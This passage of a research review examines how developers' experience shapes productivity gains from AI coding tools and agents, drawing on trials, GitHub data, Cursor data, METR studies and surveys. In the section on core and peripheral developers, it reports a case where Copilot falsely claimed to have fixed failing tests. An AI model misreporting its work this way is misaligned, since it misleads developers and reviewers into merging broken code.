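The students also built software by typing requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 and trying out the results, on a platform that hid all the code. One task was to copy a sample app, and another was to add a feature to an existing one. The researchers drew the apps for these tasks, which included a meal planner, from proposals by eight outside experts. The third task was to copy a toy app whose labels gave no clue to its purpose, so that the model could not guess the missing features. The students explored working samples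 instead of reading descriptions, because they could have pasted descriptions into the chat. One of the researchers scored every feature without knowing whose app it was.

Students' scores correlated with both computer science achievement (.39) and writing (.29), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together the two skills accounted for about 21% of the differences between students, with computer science contributing roughly twice as much as writing. The rest had other sources, which may include time pressure and imprecise tests.

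General reasoning ability could explain both correlations, since people who reason well may do better on every test. When the researchers controlled for it, the correlation with computer science fell to .28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation with writing fell to .19 and was no longer significant. Writing skill may therefore matter less than it first appeared to.

The quality of students' prompts, which an expert graded without seeing the apps, correlated more strongly with the scores (.48) than either skill did. It accounted for about half of the link between writing and performance. The researchers had expected writing to matter most for the toy app, but found no sign of this. Students who used language models more frequently tended to score lower (−.26), so frequent use of chatbots does not by itself teach people to direct them. The researchers suggest that weaker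 writers may rely on these tools more, or that relying on them weakens writing.

The students could not see any code, so those who knew more computer science could not read or repair it. The researchers think these students may have been better at breaking a problem into parts, or have had more precise words for what they wanted. If so, part of the value of a computer science education is in learning to specify what a program should do. But the study only measured correlations, so it does not show that a programming course would make anyone better at vibe coding.

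The study included no complete beginners, which limits what it can show about amateurs. Every student had completed an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming. The tasks were small graphical apps with no live customers or long-term upkeep, and strict time limits stopped several students who were close to a correct solution. The model dates from May 2025, and a newer one might need less precise requests.

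The samples also spared students from deciding what to build, which Brooks thought was the hardest part of building software. Students had a finished product to describe and compare with their own, and the platform told them whether they had tried all the sample's features. The study therefore tested how well people can describe a known target.

### How professionals direct agents

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). All had at least three years of professional experience, and the survey respondents averaged almost 13 years.

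Eleven of the 13 developers were building new features, and all eleven controlled the design by writing the plan themselves, revising the agent's draft or having the agent polish their own. They then gave the agent the work in small pieces, typically about two steps per prompt. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. One wanted users of his app to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. In his prompt, he named the keys users would press, where on the screen the score should appear and which functions the agent should change. He listed three steps and told the agent to do only the first.

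Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead on the code without necessarily reading it. They monitored its decisions and the program's behaviour, and two of them rejected software packages it tried to install. These three judged the program largely by its behaviour, as a beginner would, but they knew which of the agent's decisions to question.

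The survey respondents described similar habits. Half mentioned setting the architecture themselves, and on average they changed the agent's code about half the time. About two-thirds called their own expertise critical to using agents well. They also mostly agreed about which jobs to hand over:

| Type of work | Responses calling agents suitable | Responses calling agents unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
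| Small, simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Working code at the first attempt, with no checking | 5 | 23 |
| Business logic and work needing domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |
| Replacing human judgement | 0 | 12 |

The table fits the amplification argument, because respondents trusted agents once a person had made the open decisions and distrusted agents that had to make those decisions themselves. But the table records opinions, and the study did not measure whether careful control produced better software. The researchers say these habits may not be the best ones. They recruited survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, where enthusiasts gather, and only 6% of the people they contacted responded. Almost all the participants were men. The study had no group of beginners, so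 it cannot show how much worse someone without the expertise would have done.

Some of these habits are also out of date, since Russo and Willison both now supervise their agents more loosely. Giving agents two steps per prompt may have reflected what they could manage in 2025 more than any lasting skill. People working with agents have to relearn how much to hand over whenever the tools improve.

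### One engineer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto et al., 2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement at Itaú Unibanco, one of the largest private banks in Latin America. The bank had planned for four people to spend about 18 weeks building a digital signature service for people without accounts. In August and September 2025, one engineer built it in nine weeks using agents in four roles, one for gathering requirements, one for writing specifications, and two for coding different kinds of module.

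The engineer divided the work by how much judgement it needed. The engineer checked each piece of code the agent wrote for business rules and the parts users see, but let an agent work alone on routine infrastructure, such as message queues. Both kinds of work started from a detailed specification of the task, its limits, the tests the code had to pass and the actions the agent must not take.

The result was five features, and reviewers accepted 90% of the agents' code at first review without structural changes. Staff cost about R$60,000, against a planned R$492,000, and the AI tools cost another R$5,000 to R$7,000. All 113 integration tests, which check that the parts work together, passed, but this is weak evidence of quality because the bank's process blocked any release until they did.

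The comparison of effort with the team's earlier projects is unreliable. The researchers report a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of complexity and call it a 51% reduction, but those figures give a reduction of about 75%. They also report 2.20 units per hour for the same project, which contradicts 2.2 hours per unit. The halved timetable is more credible, though one project may have been easier than its plan assumed.

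According to the researchers, the quality of the specification mattered most. Vague specifications produced unusable code whichever tool the engineer used. The most common cause of rework was undocumented behavior in older systems, which the specification left out and the new code broke. This illustrates the first premise of the amplification argument. The engineer had four years' experience with the bank's systems, and the researchers conclude that agents multiply expertise rather than replace it.

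The researchers could not test that conclusion, because nobody with less experience attempted the same project. One of them was also the engineer, which gave the team a reason to see the project as a success. They acknowledge both problems.

The agents made up for some gaps in the engineer's knowledge, including accessibility (making software usable by people with disabilities). The only fault found after the automated tests had passed was an accessibility bug. One bug proves little, but it appeared in an area where the engineer knew less and depended more on the agents.

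The researchers also warn that the arrangement concentrates four people's tacit knowledge in one engineer. If the engineer left, the service would keep running, but nobody remaining would fully understand it. They recommend keeping the specifications and decision records detailed enough for somebody else to take over, which Naur would have thought insufficient. They also suggest using two engineers instead of one, so that the knowledge remains if either leaves.

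## Which professionals gain most, by experience

Determining how much experience matters takes records of many developers at different levels, so a single project like the one at Itaú Unibanco can't show it. Several research teams now have such records, but their results conflict. Newer and more junior developers gained most in trials of autocomplete, while public code from overlapping years shows gains only for senior developers. Experienced users of coding agents plan more and accept more of the agents' work, but it is unclear whether this means they get more done.

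### Trials of autocomplete at three companies

The evidence that juniors gain most comes from randomised trials of GitHub Copilot when it was still an autocomplete tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. According to MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, the companies designed and ran the trials and the researchers analysed the data. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

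Microsoft gave a random half of 1,746 developers access from September 2022 and the other half the following spring. Accenture gave access to 61% of 320 developers in its Southeast Asian offices in July 2023 and to the rest in December. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order in the autumn of 2023, so its comparison lasted only weeks.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails the following February raised that to 42.5%. To find the effect on people who used Copilot, the researchers divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if access raised use by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the extra users must have gained about 25%.

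By this method, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The 95% range is wide, roughly 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result was statistically significant on its own. Accenture had also abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Adding that trial's patchy data lowers the overall estimate to 21%.

Only Microsoft supplied information about experience. The researchers split its developers by tenure (time at the company) and separately by job level. They estimated gains on three measures of output, including builds, which are attempts to turn code into a running program.

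| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tenure | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer tenure | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior level | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior level | +7% | +16% | +13% |

The pattern is the same in every column, but each gap on its own is weak evidence. If tenure made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in pull requests this wide about one time in five. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

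These are percentages, but the absolute gap in output probably narrowed too. The longer-serving developers would have had to start with about three times as many pull requests as their newer colleagues to add the same number. That is unlikely, because many senior people spend less of their time coding.

Some of the difference comes from who kept using Copilot. By the end of the period, 82% of shorter-tenure developers had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-tenure developers, and the shorter-tenure group was more likely to keep using it. The researchers counted everyone who had ever tried Copilot as a user from then on, so longer-tenure developers who gave it up lowered their group's measured gain. Continued use can't be the whole explanation, since junior and senior staff kept using Copilot at similar rates and the juniors still gained more.

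Developers have since largely moved on from autocomplete, the tool used in these trials. In March 2025, the code editor Cursor had about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users, but by 2026 it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users.

### AI-written code in public projects

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026). They examined more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers in six countries made to public Python projects from 2019 through 2024.

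Developers rarely labelled AI-written code in those years, so the researchers trained a program to detect it. They collected Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. This gave them human and AI versions of code that did the same job. The detector scored 0.96 on functions it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

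By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

The researchers then compared each American developer's output across quarters. An increase from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Senior developers accounted for the whole rise, with 6.2% more commits at that level of use, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Senior developers were also the ones who began combining software libraries (packages of ready-made code) in ways that were new to them. Early-career developers, who used AI most, therefore seem to have gained least from it.

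Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. They also cite earlier research in which access to AI let senior developers spend less time on coordination and more on coding. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they did not measure the quality of the extra commits.

The study is also weaker evidence of cause than a trial, because developers chose when to use AI. The detector's mistakes bias the estimates towards zero, which may partly explain why the 3.6% is smaller than the 6% to 16% the researchers would expect from earlier experiments at the same level of use. If the detector is less accurate on beginners' code, its mistakes could also hide a gain among them.

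Daniotti and colleagues mostly measured the effects of autocomplete and chatbots, because almost all of what they studied happened before coding agents were common. Quispe and Xu date the arrival of mass-market agents to between November 2024 and May 2025.

### Who accepts the work of Cursor's agent

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data from Cursor to study what happened after the company released an agent in November 2024. In a post publicising the results, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's president, Schulz, reports that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default way of generating code. Neither the size of a typical pull request nor the share that teams later reversed changed significantly.

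Sarkar had usage data on 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations, but the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations that already used Cursor with eight that did not, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Sarkar compared changes over time, so the two groups did not have to start at the same level. The result still assumes they would otherwise have grown at the same rate, though companies that buy AI tools early may also be hiring faster or starting more projects. With only eight organisations for comparison, one unusual company could change the result a lot. The 39% is also an average for whole organisations, so it does not show which developers produced the extra work.

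The findings about experience concern a different measure, the rate at which users accept the agent's edits. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article on the study, reports that each additional 6.6 years of work experience (one standard deviation) went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. If the average user accepted 50 edits out of 100, a user with 6.6 more years would accept about 53. The relationship held when Sarkar controlled for role, industry and seniority.

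For each additional 6.6 years of experience, users were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to discuss a plan with the agent before asking for code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. People who planned first generally got more acceptable results. The planning resembles what Huang and colleagues watched professionals do, though these differences are small.

Schulz had expected less experienced developers to accept more of the agent's work, and offers three possible reasons why they did not. Experienced developers may give better instructions, give the agent better-defined tasks, or accept work more readily because they are more confident in judging it. Only better instructions would clearly mean that experience gets better work out of an agent.

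Accepting more edits doesn't necessarily make a developer more productive. A developer who accepts 53 edits and later rewrites half of them has produced less than one who accepts 40 and keeps them all. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which compares how often projects accept different agents' pull requests, warns against using acceptance as the only measure of quality, since a change that looks fine today can be hard to maintain.

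Sarkar's data give good reason not to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of skill. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, a difference more than twice as large as the one associated with 6.6 years of experience. Designers may do simpler tasks, judge the result by how it looks on the screen, or be unable to see what is wrong with the code. Any of these could also raise a beginner's acceptance rate, so the rate can rise because people know more or because they know less.

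About a quarter of the agent's users were not software engineers, and designers sent it about 75 messages a week. This suggests that agents help people outside engineering build software within companies. But some people in these jobs could already program, and a message count does not show whether any of their work reached customers.

### Core and peripheral developers

Public projects show more closely what people do with an agent's work once they have it. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that 1,701 developers had made with Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or Codex by August 2025. They ranked developers by the share of the project's pull requests each had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral.

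Core and peripheral developers had almost identical acceptance rates, 72.8% and 72.3%. But 86% of core developers' accepted changes went into the project's main version, compared with 78% of peripheral developers'. Cynthia and colleagues point to earlier research showing that a contributor's reputation affects what a project merges, so this gap may reflect trust in the person more than the quality of the code.

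Core developers used agents for less risky work than peripheral developers did. Tests and documentation made up 43% of core developers' accepted changes, while peripheral developers divided their use evenly among tests, documentation, new features and bug fixes. Core developers also wrote more review comments and revised the agent's code 28% of the time, compared with 24% for peripheral developers.

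Core and peripheral developers differed most in how they checked changes. Many projects run automatic tests on every proposed change. Among developers who merged the changes they had requested, peripheral developers merged 19% without running any checks, and core developers 11%. In one project, a peripheral developer told Copilot that its change was failing the tests. Copilot wrongly reported that it had fixed the problem, and after several more rounds the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. In another project, a core developer found that Copilot's change had failed a formatting check, fixed the formatting, cleaned up the tests and merged only when every check passed.

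The amplification argument would predict these habits, since people who know a project better verify more. But Cynthia and colleagues did not follow the code afterwards, so they don't know whether the unchecked changes caused more faults.

Peripheral developers are also not beginners, since the study excluded everyone who had not opened a pull request before 2025. Some may be veterans who occasionally help with other people's projects. The study groups developers by their share of a project's pull requests, so a person can reach the top fifth more easily in a small project than in a huge one. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore come from differences between projects, including whether they have automatic checks.

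### Starting in new languages

Quispe and Xu, whose data showed Claude Code users taking up new programming languages, also tried to find out who expanded most. They split developers in half by how many commits they had made before adopting the agent, then split each half into specialists, who worked in few languages, and generalists.

Among the more active half, specialists and generalists added almost the same number of languages to their work in the month they adopted the agent, 2.2 and 2.1 respectively. Specialists had averaged 0.75 languages a month beforehand, compared with 2.11 for generalists, so their range roughly quadrupled while the generalists' doubled.

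The less active half added about 2.9 languages, more than the more active half. This contradicts Quispe and Xu's model, in which people with more general engineering ability gain most because they are better at specifying and checking. Quispe and Xu think the number of earlier commits is a poor measure of ability. Someone with a short public record also has more languages that will count as new, even if they have used them elsewhere. The data therefore can't be used to rank developers by skill, but they do show that a narrow background limits developers less with an agent than without one.

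Much of the expansion was brief. The 2.5 additional languages in the first month fell to 1.2 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Part of the initial jump comes from the method, because the commit that marks a developer's adoption often introduces a language. When the researchers left that language out, the first month's figure fell from 2.5 to 1.6. They also included only people with at least five commits credited to Claude Code, which excludes those who tried the agent and gave up.

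### Why the results conflict

The studies ranked people by different kinds of experience and counted different things:

| Study | Tools | Experience means | Outcome | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Time at Microsoft, or job level | Pull requests, commits, builds | Newer and junior staff |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chatbots | Career stage | Commits | Senior developers |
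| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Years of work | Acceptance of edits | Experienced developers |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Four agents | Share of a project's pull requests | Acceptance and checking | Equal acceptance, more checking by core developers |
| Quispe and Xu | Claude Code | Earlier activity and range of languages | Languages used | Specialists and less active developers |

The type of tool probably explains why Sarkar's results differ from those of the Copilot trials. Among Cursor's customers, less experienced developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions, while more experienced ones accepted more of the agent's edits. Both findings come from the same product and the same kind of measure, so differences between companies can't explain the reversal. The Copilot trials found a similar pattern for autocomplete. At Microsoft, developers with below-average output before the trial accepted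 25.9% of suggestions, and those with above-average output accepted 24.2%.

Ide and Talamàs modelled this difference between advice and delegation. Someone using suggestions judges only a few lines at a time, whereas someone using an agent has to describe a whole task and check a large change, which favours people who can do both.

Agents have also raised output much more than autocomplete did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%, and that the cumulative effect reached 180% with agents that work unattended. A gap between juniors and seniors measured on Copilot in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of the size, or even the direction, of the gap today.

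Cui and Daniotti both mostly studied tools from before agents, so the type of tool can't explain why they disagree. Their different definitions of experience explain some of the disagreement. An engineer with fifteen years in the industry who joined Microsoft in 2022 counts as a newcomer in the Copilot trial but would count as a veteran in the GitHub data. If such engineers gained a lot, they would raise the figures for newcomers in one study and for veterans in the other. This can't be the full explanation, because Microsoft's juniors also gained more when grouped by job level, and few people with fifteen years' experience hold junior jobs.

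The setting may matter more. At a company, a colleague, often a more senior one, reviews a junior's pull request and catches mistakes before the code is merged. A beginner on a public project may have no such colleague. Juniors at Microsoft may therefore have gained partly by using seniors' time, and a count of seniors' own pull requests leaves out the reviewing they do. If so, the trial overstated what the company gained from juniors' use of Copilot and understated what it gained from seniors' use. None of the published figures show whether this happened.

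Counting commits or pull requests also favours people who do many small tasks, and at most companies those are more often juniors. Someone who saves work in smaller steps makes more commits without finishing more, and an expert who uses AI to restructure a whole system may produce a single pull request. This bias could explain the Copilot results, but not those of Daniotti and colleagues, who found gains for seniors when counting commits.

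Voluntary use can bias the results in either direction. If experienced developers use AI only where it suits them, their gains will seem larger than those a company would see if it required everyone to use it. In the Copilot trials, developers got access at random but chose whether to use it, and long-serving staff who stopped using it lowered their group's average. Heavy use is also easy to mistake for experience. In June 2026, 81% of Cursor's heaviest users worked with subagents, which do parts of a job for the main agent, compared with 15% of typical users. Cursor defined these groups by how much they used the agent and did not report their years of experience.

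Whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute terms explains only part of the conflict between the studies. The choice matters for the language study, where specialists gained more on one measure and about the same on the other. But the Copilot trials probably show levelling on both measures, and the GitHub data show a gain for seniors and no clear gain for beginners, which would be amplification on both.

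The disagreement about earlier tools remains, but it may be smaller than the headlines suggest because neither side's evidence is precise. The gaps between groups at Microsoft could be due to chance, and an effect that is not statistically significant among early-career developers may still be positive.

The main gap in the evidence on coding agents is how they affect output at different levels of experience. Sarkar's 39% figure covers whole organisations, and his findings about experienced users concern how often they accept the agent's code. Cynthia and colleagues compared developers' habits, and Quispe and Xu could not measure ability. A randomised trial by the research group METR found experienced developers 19% slower with AI tools, but it had no junior group. A large company could settle much of this by giving its developers an agent in random order, as the electronics manufacturer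 did with Copilot, and publishing output before and after for each experience level.

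## Speed: what trials measure and what developers report

People who say that a coding agent makes them more productive may mean that they finish each task faster, finish more tasks, or do work that is worth more to whoever pays for it. Most studies that compare experienced and inexperienced developers count output, such as commits or pull requests. The research non-profit METR has instead timed skilled programmers with and without AI, and asked hundreds of technical workers how much more valuable AI makes their work. The gains people perceive often differ greatly from those measured in trials.

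### Why a faster task need not be worth more

METR (2026) explains the difference with the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. If AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still gives four hours to each kind of work, the day produces four documents and eight pull requests. The number of pull requests doubles, but the day's work is not worth twice as much because the engineer writes no more documents.

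METR shows that the gain in value lies between 33% and 50%. The work an engineer did in a day before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. This is too low because it ignores the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The 50% figure comes from the work the engineer does in a day with AI, which would have taken twelve hours without it instead of eight. This is too high because it includes pull requests that the engineer did not think were worth an hour each. The exact gain depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If the day's value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that a balanced day is worth more than a lopsided one, the gain is 41%.

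The range widens as the tool gets faster. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Pull request falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per day | +100% | +400% |
| Speed gain on the old day's tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value of the day's work | +41% | +124% |
| Speed gain on the new day's tasks | +50% | +200% |

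"Cadillac tasks" is METR's term for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. An engineer who uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour, instead of thirty by hand, has worked thirty times faster, but the project may hardly need the dashboard.

Counts of code can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, gives a central estimate that this represents 2.5 times as much research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic formula gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. If its code is 1.8 times as long, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to around 2.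 Researchers also have agents write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

### The 2025 trial

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial regularly worked on large public projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it.

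Each developer listed real tasks from the project, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not appear to speed up the work merely by producing more lines of code or splitting one job into several pull requests.

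The developers completed 246 tasks, and those on which they could use AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine learning experts whom the researchers consulted forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about .6), so they misjudged the tool rather than their own work. They could have worked without AI whenever it was slowing them down, but Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led them to overuse it. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, which may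 be part of why it felt faster.

The tools in the trial were less reliable than today's. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting everything and writing the code by hand. The trial is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Its finding about how badly people judge their own speed is more likely to still hold, because it does not depend on the model being weak.

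### Familiarity with the code

The slowdown was larger on tasks developers said they were expert at and on tasks they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

A maintainer who knows which file to change might fix a fault in 40 minutes, while an equally good engineer new to the project might need four hours, mostly to find the right place. If describing the fault to an agent, waiting for it and checking its answer takes an hour, the maintainer loses 20 minutes and the newcomer saves three hours, although the newcomer may also check the answer less well. Developers in the trial described something similar. One, writing a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves changes, had never written that type before and said it would have taken three more hours without AI. Another thought that an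 agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

Familiarity also gives developers tacit knowledge that the AI lacks. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and put its edits in the wrong places. Another knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found this hard to convey to the model. Naur's second group of compiler writers had a problem similar to the AI's, despite having much better documentation.

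These findings complicate the amplification argument. Knowing a project well helps people direct an agent and notice its mistakes, but it also lets them work quickly without one, which leaves less time for the agent to save. Most people are not in these maintainers' position, and Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task, and those with Google's AI features spent about 21% less time on it. That estimate also had a wide confidence interval, and the researchers had chosen the task, so nobody started with five years' experience of it.

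### The second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the true effect could be zero in either group.

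METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and more and more of them refused. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected AI to help them most, so any gains they get from it are missing from the average.

Developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time on five of a developer's ten two-hour jobs and makes no difference to the other five. AI saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer submits only the five jobs on which AI makes no difference, the trial shows no saving. One participant admitted avoiding jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

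METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who expect to lose many hours by working without AI need more money to agree to it, so the cut probably excluded the people and tasks with the largest expected gains from AI.

Agents made task times harder to measure. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does an unrelated job during the 50 minutes the agent needs, it is unclear whether they should report 10 minutes or 60. Reporting 60 hides most of the time saved, while reporting 10 leaves out the time lost switching between jobs. Some developers also abandoned tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on long tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is.

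Most of these problems push the estimate towards zero, and METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But its evidence for the size of the change is very weak. Developers who refuse to work without AI are acting on what they expect from it, and developers' expectations in the first trial were wrong. They may also refuse more because of the effort AI saves them than because of speed. One participant compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

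An outside blogger's re-analysis suggests that developers' forecasts of how much time AI will save have some predictive value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data and found that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The estimates for individual developers also varied, and the largest saving was 25%.

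TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave a saving of about 20%, which is a rough upper guess. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, deliberately favoured high estimates, and did not calculate the uncertainty. The analysis also does not show whether the developers who gained most were more skilled, more used to agents or working on easier projects.

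### What technical workers say they gain

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 people in technical jobs between February and April 2026. About a quarter were software engineers and more than a third were academics or PhD students, while most of the others were researchers, founders or managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used agents for only seven months.

The survey asked how much faster people worked and, in three ways, how much more value they produced. One question asked how long last month's work, or work of equal value, would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median reported speedup was 3 times, and the three medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier and expected 2.5 times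 by March 2027.

Respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value, which fits METR's account of Cadillac tasks, though METR had expected a wider gap. METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of both gains. Two of the value questions should have produced the same answer but didn't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. As far as METR knows, that trial is the only study to compare developers' estimates with measured times for the same people, and the developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points.

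METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value.

People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may have learned to get more out of it, or those who found it useful may have kept using it.

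Records of what people did also cannot replace a trial. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined the Claude Code sessions of seven of its technical staff and estimated that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave the agent. Its author considers this a soft upper limit because people choose to give an agent the work it is good at. He or she believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

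### Use and trust in the developer surveys

The large developer surveys show how much programmers rely on AI and when they trust it, but they do not measure speed. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Its summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them every day, and that a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with them.

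Developers most often use AI to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find and fix faults (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. The METR trial found the least benefit on familiar work, so developers may be using AI most where it saves them least time. But familiar work is also where they can most easily see whether the AI is wrong, and the answers on trust suggest that this matters to them:

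| How far respondents trust AI's output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025, but the figures aren't comparable because the 2026 survey offered different answers. The 87% includes every answer except "not for most tasks", so it counts people who would use AI only for low-risk jobs. They might have chosen distrust in 2025, when the question was simply how far they trusted AI's accuracy. The share of respondents favourable towards AI tools changed much less, from 60% to 62%.

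In the 2025 edition of the survey, described in The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 20% of veteran developers highly distrusted AI's accuracy and 3% highly trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey from early that year, in which early- and mid-career developers might turn to AI first when learning something, while experienced ones still started with technical documentation. Experienced developers can distrust AI and still use agents well. In Sarkar's data on Cursor, experienced users accept more of the agent's edits. People who doubt an agent may also take more care over what they ask it to do.

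These figures describe people who chose to answer. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so regular visitors are more likely to see it. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the question about AI use changed in 2026, and that Stack Overflow no longer asks whether people are developers by profession. Stack Overflow publishes each person's answers, so other researchers could break down the 2026 results by experience.

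Some surveys also come from companies that could benefit from the results. Stack Overflow designed the early-2026 survey with OpenAI, according to its *A look back before we look forward*. The company also sells what it calls verified technical knowledge to AI companies, and one of the survey's headline findings is that 93% of respondents want AI to cite its sources. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports a survey in which agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging and understanding it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned that survey. The finding may well be right, but Undo had an obvious reason to publish it.

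### Does AI amplify what an organisation already is?

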